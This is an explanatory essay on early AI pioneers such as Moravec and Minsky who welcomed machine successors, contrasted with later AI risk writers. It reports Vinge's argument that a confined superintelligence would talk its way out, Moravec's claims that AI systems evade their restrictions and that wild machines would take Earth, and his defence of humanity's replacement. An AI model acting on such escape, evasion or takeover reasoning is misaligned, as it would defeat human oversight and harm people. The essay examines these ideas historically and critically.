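# From welcoming machine successors to fearing them: AI pioneers and AI risk thinkers

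## The forecast that machines would surpass and succeed humans

Since the 1950s, some computer scientists and mathematicians have forecast that machines will surpass human intelligence and replace humans as the leading intelligence on Earth. A machine successor is an artificial mind, or a population of them, that does this. A succession is the passing of control over the future from humans to machines, whether or not any humans survive it. Some early forecasters, above all the roboticist Hans Moravec and the artificial intelligence (AI) researcher Marvin Minsky, largely welcomed the prospect. Later writers on the risks of AI, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, accepted much of the forecast but judged that a succession by machines with the wrong goals would be catastrophic.

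Minsky's *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), an article for *Scientific American*, ends by answering its title: "Yes, but they will be our children." Minsky adds that humans owe their minds to everything that lived and died in the course of evolution, and must ensure that this work does not end in "meaningless waste". In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) take the opposite view. They reject the idea that humanity's death at the hands of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would be a noble sacrifice for a brighter future, and write that it "will be a waste".

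Minsky and the pair Yudkowsky and Soares disagree less directly than their shared word suggests. Minsky counts people who have replaced their own brains with machinery among humanity's heirs, while Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a machine that kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't object to successors as such. They think humanity should build superintelligence someday, once people understand far better what they are doing.

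Minsky (1927–2016) spent his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he co-founded the laboratory now called CSAIL, according to MIT News' *Marvin Minsky, “father of artificial intelligence,” dies at 88*. Moravec (born 1948) worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. He called intelligent machines "mind children", meaning humanity's offspring by culture rather than genes, and gave his 1988 book that title. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1916–2009) held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory when he published his argument about self-improving machines, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction.

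The risk writers came a generation or two later. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, dates its turn towards formal work to the 2000s and gives most of the credit to Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Yudkowsky (born 1979) founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. Nate Soares is its president. Bostrom (born 1973), a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and later wrote *Superintelligence*.

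### Moravec's estimate from hardware

Moravec contributed a date to the forecast. It grew out of a disagreement with his doctoral adviser, John McCarthy, who believed that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that his work on robot vision in the early 1970s led him to disagree. The laboratory's mainframe could not manage even simple stereoscopic vision in real time, and vision is only part of what a nervous system does.

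He first estimated the brain's computing power by counting its switching operations and comparing them with switching in circuits. He got about a trillion operations a second, when AI researchers' machines did a million. Colleagues thought this estimate was horribly pessimistic.

For his 1988 book he wanted a sounder conversion rate between nerve tissue and computing, and he took it from the retina. The retina is a piece of brain that happens to sit at the back of the eye, anatomists understand it unusually well, and roboticists had already written programs that do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out the later version of the calculation:

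1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina gets through about ten such million-point images a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
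4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching it takes 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, which is 100 trillion instructions a second.

The 1988 figure was ten times lower. Moravec explains that he had scaled up by the number of neurons then, and later switched to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones.

| Estimate | Operations a second for a whole brain | Machine he had in mind | Date |
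|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked microprocessors, with funding on the scale of the Apollo programme | About ten years on |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 paper | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | The 2020s |

The target rose a hundredfold in 24 years. But the forecast date barely moved between 1988 and 1998, because the price of computing had begun to fall faster.

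The price matters because Moravec did not think anyone would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of "original-model humans" were available. Human-like machines would make economic sense at about $1,000 a brain. His figures allow a rough check on the date. The best supercomputers of 1998 did a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars, or roughly 0.1 MIPS per dollar. A $1,000 brain needs 100,000 MIPS per dollar, a millionfold improvement that takes about twenty doublings. Computers would reach that level around 2018 if MIPS per dollar doubled every year, the pace Moravec saw in the late 1990s, or around 2028 if it doubled every eighteen months, the pace of the 1980s.

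By the same arithmetic, even large errors in the brain estimate change the forecast date relatively little. On Moravec's own 1998 figures, the brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, so scaling by volume instead of neuron count raises the estimate a hundredfold. With computing power doubling every eighteen months, that difference delays the date by only ten years. The forecast depends much more on the doubling continuing. Moravec answered doubters by pointing out that engineers had written many articles in the mid-1970s explaining why chips could not shrink much further, and that chip progress then sped up.

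He also checked the estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked through chess moves at a speed equal to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But the check is weaker than it looks, because Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction and could have found a different one equally plausible if Deep Blue's speed had been different.

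The calculation leaves out software. It allows only about 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which Moravec conceded was probably too few to simulate a real one. He was assuming very efficient programs that reproduce what assemblies of thousands of neurons do together. He expected such programs to appear because, in his field, programs had become more capable as computers got faster. At 1 MIPS a vision program could track a white line, at 10 a complex patch of grey, and at 100 a road. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of the whole argument, took the opposite view that the main bottleneck was finding the right algorithms, so hardware trends were a poor guide to dates.

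Moravec did allow time for the programs to develop. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) described four generations of robots, each lasting about a decade. The first, in 2000–2010, would have the computing power of a reptile. The second would learn like a small mammal, the third would model the world like a primate, and the fourth, in 2030–2040, would reason on a human scale. He expected the fourth generation to design its own successors. In the headline of an interview with him the next year, kept in Elon University's archive of predictions, *Wired* wrote that robots would match humans by 2040 and then displace them as the dominant form of life, and that Moravec wasn't worried.

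### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea of robots that design better robots leads to the older half of the forecast. Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip humans and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes this remark and traces Good's more specific mechanism to 1959. The version usually cited is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965).

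Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could. Chalmers explains why this process would repeat. If humans built the first such machine, it could design something better than the best that humans can design. The machine is itself a human design, so it could design something better than itself. The new machine could then do the same, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make.

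He added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers quotes the passage but stops just before those words. The later risk writers are mainly concerned with whether this condition will hold. Good himself was not gloomy in 1965. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

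Chalmers turns the argument into three premises, which make it easier to see where a sceptic can get off:

- There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
- If so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- If so, there will soon be AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse.

Each premise assumes that nothing intervenes, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. Moravec's hardware estimate is relevant only to the first premise, so the last depends on Good's reasoning.

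That last premise requires gains that do not shrink too quickly from one machine to the next. If one machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the next manages 5%, the next 2.5%, and the gains keep halving, the machines never stop improving but level off about 21% above the first. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky's later paper on this problem of returns, opens with Good's 1965 paragraph. Chalmers points out another assumption, that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured and compared across systems.

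A runaway could also come from increasing computing speed. Chalmers credits this idea to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and quotes a short version that Yudkowsky published in 1996, as a teenager. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and AIs take over that work. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) add up to four years, so speed would double infinitely many times within four years. Physical limits would eventually stop this, but Chalmers argues that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits, so machines could still far surpass human brains before the process stopped.

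### Vinge and the singularity

Vinge combined Moravec's trend with Good's mechanism in a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) cites *Mind Children* on the steady growth of computer hardware and quotes Good at length on what happens once machines surpass humans. Vinge concluded from the hardware trend that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

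Vinge called the event the Singularity. He had used the word in print in 1983, and the mathematician John von Neumann had used it in conversation in the 1950s to describe a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technical progress getting ever faster. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and thought it would make human models of the future stop working. He compared the change to the rise of humankind. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, while humans can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials faster still would be about as hard for people to predict as people are for animals.

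Vinge wrote that software would probably involve many false starts, so the Singularity would come only after hardware had moved well past the level of the brain. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop on machine intelligence accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than anyone had assumed, which could leave the computers of the time short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Vinge acknowledged that the Singularity might never happen if the minority was right.

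If machines could surpass humans, he thought nobody could prevent it, because the economic and military advantages of each advance in automation were too great for any ban to hold. He did not expect confinement to work either. He compared a confined machine to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, and thought the person would eventually talk their way out. He also thought built-in rules would fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

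Vinge's essay could lead a reader to welcome machine successors, as Moravec did, or to fear them, as Yudkowsky came to. Vinge named the physical extinction of humanity as one possible outcome and suggested it might not be the most frightening. He also imagined a best case in which humans become their own successors and live for as long as the universe can support them. He closed by doubting that notions of good and evil built for separate, unchanging minds would still apply.

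### Uploading, alignment and existential risk

The hope that humans might become their own successors rests on mind uploading, which means copying or moving a person's mind from the brain into a computer. In a 1994 article, Minsky explained why he thought it feasible. He argued that it should be enough to reproduce what each part of the brain does to the others, without copying every molecule, because a working brain must already be insensitive to most of the small details of its parts. He estimated that the copy would need a trillion components. A million construction machines, each making a thousand parts a second, could produce them in about seventeen minutes. Chalmers treats it as open to serious argument whether the copy would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. These questions matter here because a successor that used to be a human is much easier to welcome.

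Alignment concerns successors that were never human. An AI is aligned if it pursues the goals its makers intended, or goals that humans would endorse. Burden et al. point out that one must always specify whom an AI is aligned with, since it can follow the values of one person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Good's requirement that the machine be "docile enough" was an early and rather casual version of alignment.

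An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. The second part covers futures in which people survive but lose any say in what happens next. It also makes the term depend on a value judgement. If machines outlived the last biological human, someone who counts machine descendants as part of humanity's prospects could deny that an existential catastrophe had occurred, while someone who doesn't would consider it the worst event in history.

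Both groups expected machines to surpass their makers, but they judged that prospect oppositely. The later writers may have inherited the forecast from the earlier ones and changed only the verdict, or they may have reached it independently, since anyone who takes Good's argument seriously will end up near the same prediction. The similarity of the forecasts fits both explanations, but evidence of who read whom, and who borrowed what, might show which is right. The two groups' verdicts differ partly over facts, such as what goals a machine successor would have if nobody took special care over them, and partly over whether a world of thriving machines and no people would be a loss at all.

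## Moravec's case for welcoming machine descendants

Moravec welcomed machine successors because he regarded them as humanity's children, and he did not think parents should mourn when their children outdo them. He set out the case in *Mind Children* (1988), developed it in talks and interviews during the 1990s, and pushed it furthest in a second book, *Robot* (1999). In his account, the machines look after people for some generations, and then humanity in its present form comes to an end, which he thought was a good outcome.

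### Why machines would count as heirs

The argument begins with heredity. Genes once carried almost everything that one generation passed to the next. Humans also pass on languages, tools, laws and sciences, and this cultural inheritance changes far faster than the genetic one. In *Mind Children* Moravec borrowed an idea from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had proposed that life began as clay crystals and that DNA, at first only a helper to the crystals, eventually displaced them in what he called a genetic takeover. Moravec thought culture was now displacing DNA in the same way. Culture still needs human bodies to sustain it, but machines do more of that work each year, and he expected them eventually to do all of it, including building and improving themselves.

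In a passage from the book, quoted in The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, Moravec described the human race as "usurped by its own artificial progeny", though he denied that this would be oblivion. Wright (2026), in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*, quotes a 1987 text in which Moravec announced "This is the end" and looked forward to descendants "in whom we can take pride".

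Moravec put the point more simply to the science fiction writer Charles Platt in *Superhumanism*, an interview that *Wired* printed in 1995. He argued that evolution fitted people to live in villages of up to 200 relatives and friends, but they now live in cities of millions of strangers and do jobs that they have to learn the way animals learn circus tricks. Most of them would starve if they gave up technology, so he proposed that people change themselves and also build "robot children" suited to the new conditions from the start.

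*Mind Children* also defends pattern-identity, the view that the process going on in your head and body makes you the person you are, and that anything that kept the process running would preserve you. Moravec had an argument for this in high school. He imagined replacing the neurons in a brain one at a time with manufactured parts that do the same job, until none is left. The owner behaves as before throughout. He asked a student who thought no machine could be truly human at what point the humanness disappears. In a passage quoted by Seyringer (2014) in *Post zerebrale Utopien*, Moravec gave a reason why someone might go through with the replacement. He imagined a brain on life support that already operates rented artificial bodies through electronic links. When the grey matter begins to fail, its owner can use the same electronics to replace it.

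The neuron argument is weaker than it seems. Removing grains one by one eventually destroys a heap, even though nobody can say which grain made the difference. Likewise, failing to find a crucial neuron does not show that nothing was lost. Even if the argument works, it covers only machines that used to be people, not a robot that began as a cleaning appliance. To count that robot as a continuation of humanity, one has to think that the pattern worth preserving is human culture as a whole, which is a much stronger claim than saying that an uploaded person is still the same person.

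Moravec also argued that humanity will not last. He told Platt that people would sooner or later face something they could not deal with, such as an ice age, an unstable sun, an incurable disease or a large comet, and that only beings who had changed themselves fundamentally could survive it. If so, humanity can leave either descendants of another kind or nothing. But Moravec expected machines to match humans by 2040, and most of these disasters are rare or very distant. They give people a reason to have successors eventually, but hardly any reason to have them this century. His own forecasts also weaken the argument. In his 1994 talk on how robots would inherit human minds, he expected intelligent machines to tame the asteroids that threaten Earth, and such machines could do this for humans who stay as they are.

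Moravec said robots will learn everything they know from people and will imitate human goals and methods, which would make them humanity's heirs rather than just its successors. Later writers doubt that such goals would last. When Platt said the machines would bring about "our demise", Moravec replied, "I don't consider it a demise." He thought the robots would continue humanity, and would no more cause its extinction than children cause the extinction of the adults before them. Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview Moravec gave that year, recounts the version in *Mind Children*, in which humans benefit from the machines' labour for a while, then the machines leave to seek their fortunes and their aged human parents quietly fade away.

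Real parents grow old and fade away whether or not they have children, but humanity as a whole does not age like that. In the story Moravec told Platt, humanity's machine descendants eventually bring it to an end.

Apart from kinship, Moravec wanted successors because he found the prospect of humans carrying on as they are rather dull. "More millennia of the same old human soap opera?" he asked Platt, adding that people had surely played out most of the interesting plots already. He thought minds without human limits would have better stories. This is a value judgement, and people who love human life as it is can reject it without disputing any of his predictions.

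*30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list that the pseudonymous essayist Gwern drew up for an interviewer, attributes to Moravec the statement that robots displacing humans is "the best thing we could hope for". Those words come from the *Wired* interview, where they are Platt's summary of Moravec's view, but the summary seems fair. According to Huxiu, Moravec said around the time of *Robot* that producing artificial offspring who surpass humans as far as possible was the noblest role he could imagine for the human race.

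### A pension from birth

Moravec had a fairly detailed plan for what would happen to humans as their machine descendants took over. In his 1994 talk, he started from an economic problem. As robots take over farming and manufacturing, people move into services and entertain one another for a living. This works today because the people who grow food and make goods spend part of their wages on services, which robots do not do. As the last workers leave the basic industries, money stops flowing back to everyone else and accumulates with the owners. In what he called the ridiculous extreme, robots would fill warehouses with essentials that nobody could afford.

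Moravec did not expect matters to go that far, because the majority would vote the system out before it let a few idle families dominate them. His remedy was to expand the American Social Security system, which already moves money from workers to retired people. Governments would tax the robot industries, add the proceeds to the pension fund, and gradually lower the retirement age until it reached birth. He knew the payments could go by another name, but he liked the symbolism of "pension" because he was describing the retirement of the "original-model human race".

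In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, conducted by the artist Dike Blair in the early 1990s, Moravec said that despite his "free-market reflexes" he saw no alternative to redistribution of the kind that socialist societies practise. He argued that incentives to work harder make no sense when even the best human worker cannot compete with a machine. Trade unions had once spread the gains from new technology by spreading the work, but he thought this method was no longer effective. Poor countries could host robot factories and live on the taxes, much as Kuwait lives on oil, with international regulation to protect those that could not protect themselves.

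Moravec told Platt that by around 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots. He later became more cautious, and in his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots* he predicted that robot brains would only start to rival human intelligence by 2050. He did not worry that people would be bored without work. Hunter-gatherers in a good climate could get several days' food from an afternoon of fishing or picking berries. He took this as evidence that humans are well suited to being idle rich, and he called the coming arrangement "paradise with plumbing".

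### Laws inside the companies

The pensions depend on the robot companies continuing to pay tax, and by then no humans work in those companies. Machines take over the assembly lines first, then bookkeeping, then product design, and finally management. Moravec thought people would keep three kinds of power over such companies. The companies need human customers, courts can fine or dissolve a company even when there is nobody to imprison, and only humans vote, so humans write the tax laws.

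Moravec saw nothing wrong with keeping superior minds in what he called "disenfranchised bondage". Enslaving a human takes force and constant vigilance because humans inherit motives that resist it, but an engineer can build a robot that enjoys serving. He pointed to worker castes among insects and to self-sacrificing mothers as natural examples of creatures that serve others willingly.

Control would come mainly from inside the software. In Moravec's design, a company's mind has two parts:

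- A very powerful planner reasons about the world, simulates possible actions and works out what each would lead to.
- A set of much simpler modules then marks each outcome as good or bad, and these marks give the company its character.

Moravec would put the law in the simpler modules. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots had three built-in laws, but Moravec imagined including perhaps the entire body of corporate law, with human rights and antitrust rules, and attaching a weight to each rule. If the planner found that the company could double its profits by cornering the world supply of some metal, the antitrust rule would mark this outcome as bad and the planner would try another idea. A company with such a mind would not want to cheat, so nobody would need to catch it cheating. Moravec expected these companies to be so trustworthy that they would be "happy to die to ensure their legality".

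Moravec foresaw that companies would sometimes find creative interpretations of their laws, so people would need a period of tuning to make the rules work as intended. Accident or malice could still produce a rogue with superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals. He therefore wanted police clauses, which would make law-abiding companies band together against an outlaw, cut off its supplies and if necessary use force. Antitrust clauses would break up any company that grew dangerously large. Other clauses would limit the powers that companies could sell to people, since someone with a grudge could do great harm with a superhuman robot.

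Platt objected that Moravec was adding a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first, and that the whole system looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people built it, and that writing these laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

Police clauses protect people when one company goes wrong and the others stay sound. They help much less if the fault is in the core laws that all the companies share, because then the police have the same fault. Tuning is similarly limited because it works on loopholes that people notice, and a planner far more intelligent than its supervisors may find some that they never notice.

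### Wild machines in space

Humans also endanger the arrangement, because no corporate law governs their minds. Moravec thought it would probably become possible to replace every part of a person's body and brain with something better while preserving the person. Some people would want this badly enough to do it in secret if governments banned it, and an unregulated superhuman might trample the planet by accident. His compromise was to let people on Earth improve themselves within broad human bounds. Anyone who wanted more would have to give up their legal standing as a human, their vote, their pension and the right to live on Earth, in return for a severance payment large enough to set up a home in space. He wondered whether voters might let one copy of the person emigrate and another stay behind, adjusted to prefer staying.

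Companies would move into space because high taxes would make large plants on Earth expensive, while demanding customers would force them to run ever bigger research projects. An asteroid has plenty of minerals and sunlight, and no residents nearby for noise to disturb. A small seed colony of robots could land on one and build everything else from local materials, including more robots.

In Moravec's scenario, a parent company then goes bankrupt and its research division carries on without supervision. He told Platt that the result is "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". In his 1994 talk he called such divisions ex-companies, the emigrants ex-humans, and both together "Exes". The ex-humans never had built-in laws. An ex-company starts out with its old laws, but it rarely meets the situations that trigger them, and it keeps redesigning itself with no human voters to direct the changes.

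Moravec's plan for controlling the machines would itself steadily produce machines outside that control. The taxes that fund human pensions would also push companies off the planet. Competition would keep companies trying to please human customers, but it would also bankrupt some of them and leave their outposts with no parent company.

He expected the Exes to form an ecology, with predators, parasites, mergers and bargains. He also expected a good deal of decency, because Exes would live indefinitely and could remember their dealings with billions of others, so a trustworthy one would get far more partners than a cheat. Each would keep a rarely altered constitution of basic principles, and over time natural selection among these constitutions would give the machine world its morals.

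Moravec accepted that a good reputation protects an Ex only if others have some reason to deal with it, and that slow minds would have little to offer fast ones. An Ex that fails to keep up with its neighbours is likely to be "eaten", he wrote, with its matter, energy and useful thoughts serving another's goals. He thought this might be the routine fate of humans who stay too long on Earth before converting. A few might escape beyond the solar system, like newly hatched turtles crossing a beach under a flock of hungry birds.

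Moravec suggested in 1994 that the companies' police clauses might extend to a planetary defence, which would protect people who never leave Earth. A year later he no longer seemed to count on it. He told Platt that humanity would not last long once the wild machines wanted Earth for their own purposes, but that the takeover would be "swift and painless" because people would not know what had hit them.

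Moravec took consolation in expecting that the machines would be interested in their ancestors, as humans are in the origins of life, and would be able to bring them back. They would do this by tracing events backwards atom by atom and running the whole of human civilisation as a simulation, which would take a trivial amount of resources. Using a physical limit on how much information a given amount of matter can hold, he calculated that the mass of one human body could store the living worlds of a thousand galaxies. He thought people in such simulations would be safer than ever, as the valued possessions of powerful minds. He even concluded that this has almost certainly happened already, since the machines could run human history many times and the original ran at most once.

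All of this consolation depends on pattern-identity, the view that a person is a pattern. The machines have moved humanity somewhere safer only if that view is true. Otherwise, they have killed everyone and kept only detailed records of them.

Platt asked about people who did not want this future. "They'll get used to it," Moravec said. He said nobody would force robots on anyone. People would choose to buy a cleaning robot, then one that learns, then one with a personality, then one that also has intelligence. But he had just told Platt that individuals influence progress about as much as mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. It is hard to see how someone who buys a cleaning robot has consented to the end of the human race, particularly if refusing to buy one would have made no difference. Moravec put the probability of his projection at 50 per cent or more.

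### Weizenbaum's charge of genocide

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, was the fiercest critic of this vision. He came from a Jewish family in Berlin and fled Nazi Germany in 1936. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he later turned against much of his field. According to Platt, Weizenbaum complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The mathematician Roger Penrose also objected to Moravec's ideas, using the word "horrific" twice in a long essay about them.

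Weizenbaum explained the comparison to Pörksen (2023), in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, the English version of a conversation from 1998. He thought that such machines, if anyone could build them at all, were many generations away, and that arguing with enthusiasts about feasibility only spurred them on. He was worried about the present, because the idea that a human being is an information-processing machine, which a robot can replace, was already gaining authority. The worst crimes of the twentieth century, he said, became possible because the perpetrators denied their victims' humanity, as the Nazis did when they portrayed Jews as vermin. He argued that people who see humans as "meat machines" need not respect them either, and so the end of humanity comes to seem bearable.

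Pörksen pressed Weizenbaum on an earlier remark that Moravec was aiming at a "final solution to the question of humanity". Weizenbaum said that of course Moravec did not practise the Hitler salute in front of a mirror. He thought it unsurprising that a German Jew would draw this analogy where someone else might notice something different. He saw in both Moravec's vision and Nazism a contempt for actual people and the fantasy of a perfect new man. He also accused male AI researchers of envying women's ability to bear children. This is the weakest part of the interview, because even if the accusation were true, it would not show whether the project was wrong.

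Some of Moravec's language supports the charge of contempt. A draft of his next book referred to "Earth's small-minded biological natives", and he joked to Platt that the machines could save space in their simulations by leaving out the unimportant parts of humanity. The charge is harder to reconcile with his proposals, which would give every human an income for life and legal protection, and would let only humans vote. Weizenbaum's claim about metaphors also needs more support than he gave it. Doctors have described the heart as a pump for centuries without losing respect for their patients. The vermin metaphor did harm as part of a campaign of hatred, and Moravec did not hate anyone.

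Moravec and Weizenbaum debated in Germany before an audience that sided with Weizenbaum. Moravec recalled in 2026 that Weizenbaum had accused him of essentially talking about the genocide of biological humans. According to Huxiu, Moravec remembered thinking at the time that no species exists forever.

This does not answer Weizenbaum, because every person dies too, and that is no defence to murder. Moravec gave Platt some better replies: that the robots continue humanity, that people adopt them by choice, and that the machines can restore whoever they displace. He could have added that nobody in his story sets out to exterminate humans. But he also foresaw machines taking the planet from people who had chosen to stay on it, and for that stage only the promise of restoration is left as a reply.

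### What Moravec conceded in 2026

A few years after *Robot*, Moravec stopped publishing and giving talks. He had grown tired of travelling to persuade people, and preferred to work at Seegrid, the industrial robot company he had helped found. In April 2026 he agreed to see a journalist from *New York* magazine, which ran the interview in July as "Hans Moravec Was Right About AI. Is He Right About the Fate of Humanity?" He was 77 and living in a retirement community in Pennsylvania. He spent most of the day in a reclining chair because of myasthenia gravis, an autoimmune disease that weakens the muscles, and passed the time there talking to ChatGPT about nuclear power, starships and AI.

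Moravec felt that events had borne out his forecast, though accounts differ slightly on how strongly he put it. Huxiu reports him saying that AI is broadly on track and will not take much longer, while Handley (2026), in *La sorprendente predicción de Hans Moravec sobre la inteligencia artificial*, reports him saying that it is moving even faster than he expected.

Moravec admitted to one large mistake, about how engineers would turn computing power into intelligence. He had expected advanced AI to consist of purpose-built modules, each encoding a particular ability or allowing or forbidding a particular kind of behaviour. Modern systems such as ChatGPT are instead neural networks, which develop their internal structure from data with little human guidance. Geoffrey Hinton had worked on an early form of them in the 1980s, down the corridor from Moravec at Carnegie Mellon, but Moravec had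 not taken them seriously. Researchers seemed to him to be copying the outward form of a brain without understanding it, like islanders who build a bamboo control tower and hope that aeroplanes will come. He was amazed when the approach produced machines that could pass for human in conversation.

This mistake matters more for the handover than for the date. By Huxiu's account, when Moravec first pictured humans as parents raising machine children, he thought people would decide every nuance of the machines' motives and write it into their software. Neural networks don't allow this, because engineers grow them rather than write them. He pointed out that they already get around the restrictions people place on them, and he did not expect such restrictions to work very well. He said humans will have to make way for the machines in either case.

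The concession removes the central feature of his 1994 scheme, which put the law in a simple part of the company's mind, separate from the planner, where people could read and rewrite it. A neural network has no such part that engineers can simply open and edit. They can reward it for lawful behaviour and hope that the right motives develop. Moravec's earlier robots also learned from rewards, but people wrote the modules that gave the rewards, and those modules stayed in the finished machine as its likes and dislikes. Gwern had suggested asking him whether internal laws for robot companies still looked like a plausible way to align AI, and his remarks to the magazine imply that they do not.

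Moravec has not changed his mind about whether humans should be replaced. His claims about culture, personal identity and the mortality of species never depended on anyone controlling the machines. Control was meant to give humans, as the machines' parents, a long and comfortable retirement. Huxiu notes that even in the 1990s he allowed for an Oedipal conflict, in which robots that had evolved in space might come back to destroy the last of their biological ancestors. He did not look forward to this, but it did not seem to trouble him much. If people cannot set the machines' motives, the conflict could come before humans get that retirement.

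Uploading still appeals to others. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) describes a recent Silicon Valley dinner where the host told a table of AI workers that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, because they could upload themselves instead. Moravec told his interviewer that even in the 1990s he had never expected to live long enough to upload himself. He no longer wants to, and says it sounds uncomfortable and rather painful.

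## Minsky and other pioneers who both welcomed and warned

Moravec expected people to lose control of their machine descendants eventually, and this did not greatly trouble him. Minsky shared his hopes for such descendants but worried much more than Moravec did that people would build them badly. Several other founders of computing also mixed hope with alarm, so they do not divide neatly into optimists and worriers. Even Moravec wrote, in a passage of *Mind Children* that Muehlhauser quotes, that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", though he thought people had very little choice about building them if their culture was to survive.

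### Outgrowing the brain

Minsky's 1994 article begins with ageing. Average lifespans had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, but the maximum had stayed near 115. Minsky attributed this limit to natural selection, which favours genes that leave many descendants and does little to preserve a body once its young can manage alone. One species of Mediterranean octopus stops eating after it spawns and starves to death. If a biologist removes a certain gland, it keeps eating and lives twice as long.

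Minsky did not think curing diseases one at a time would get people past the limit. Every cell runs thousands of chemical processes that occasionally go wrong at random, and the body has no master plan to check itself against, whereas many computers keep spare copies of their most important programs. He suspected that animals never evolved such a plan because error correction that thorough would also stop mutation, leaving their descendants unable to adapt.

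Minsky proposed replacing the body's parts instead. He reasoned that engineers could build substitutes for hearts and muscles because they work as pumps and motors. The brain is harder to replace, because someone who received another person's brain would lose the knowledge that made them who they were. But Minsky thought surgeons might replace a brain piece by piece. It probably stores each fragment of knowledge in several places, so the older parts could retrain the new ones. Later, engineers could add new abilities through millions of tiny electrodes in the bundle of nerves that joins the brain's two halves.

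Human stupidity bothered Minsky at least as much as death. He saw no sign that people were getting wiser, and he doubted that longer lives alone would help, because people learn slowly. The psychologist Thomas Landauer had reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures and listened to music, and found that nobody retained more than about two bits a second for long. At that rate, a person who learned for twelve hours a day for a hundred years would retain about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. To a mind a million times faster than a brain, half a minute would seem as long as a year does to most people.

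By the end of this process, people would have turned themselves into machines. Minsky therefore thought it made little sense to ask whether machines would replace humans, as if there were an "us" and a "them", and he preferred Moravec's idea of mind children. This answer is reasonable for people who have gone through the replacement themselves, but the article also discusses minds composed from scratch. Minsky asked what such minds should know, how many of them people should make, and who should decide their attributes. These questions suggest that he didn't consider every possible mind child acceptable.

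Minsky also complained that traditional ethics values only individuals, when cultures and sciences matter too. Someone who agrees can be glad that science continues in machines, even without humans. When Minsky tried out his ideas on several groups, at least three quarters of the audience seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. This worried him, and he wondered whether people so resigned to dying might be dangerous.

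Minsky ended his 1994 article by saying that people have a duty to see that the work of evolution does not end in waste. He said little about how they might fail in that duty, but he did warn that they must take care with anything that can reproduce itself, including people. By his figures, a machine that copied itself once a week could have a billion copies in less than a year.

### What Minsky meant by "racist"

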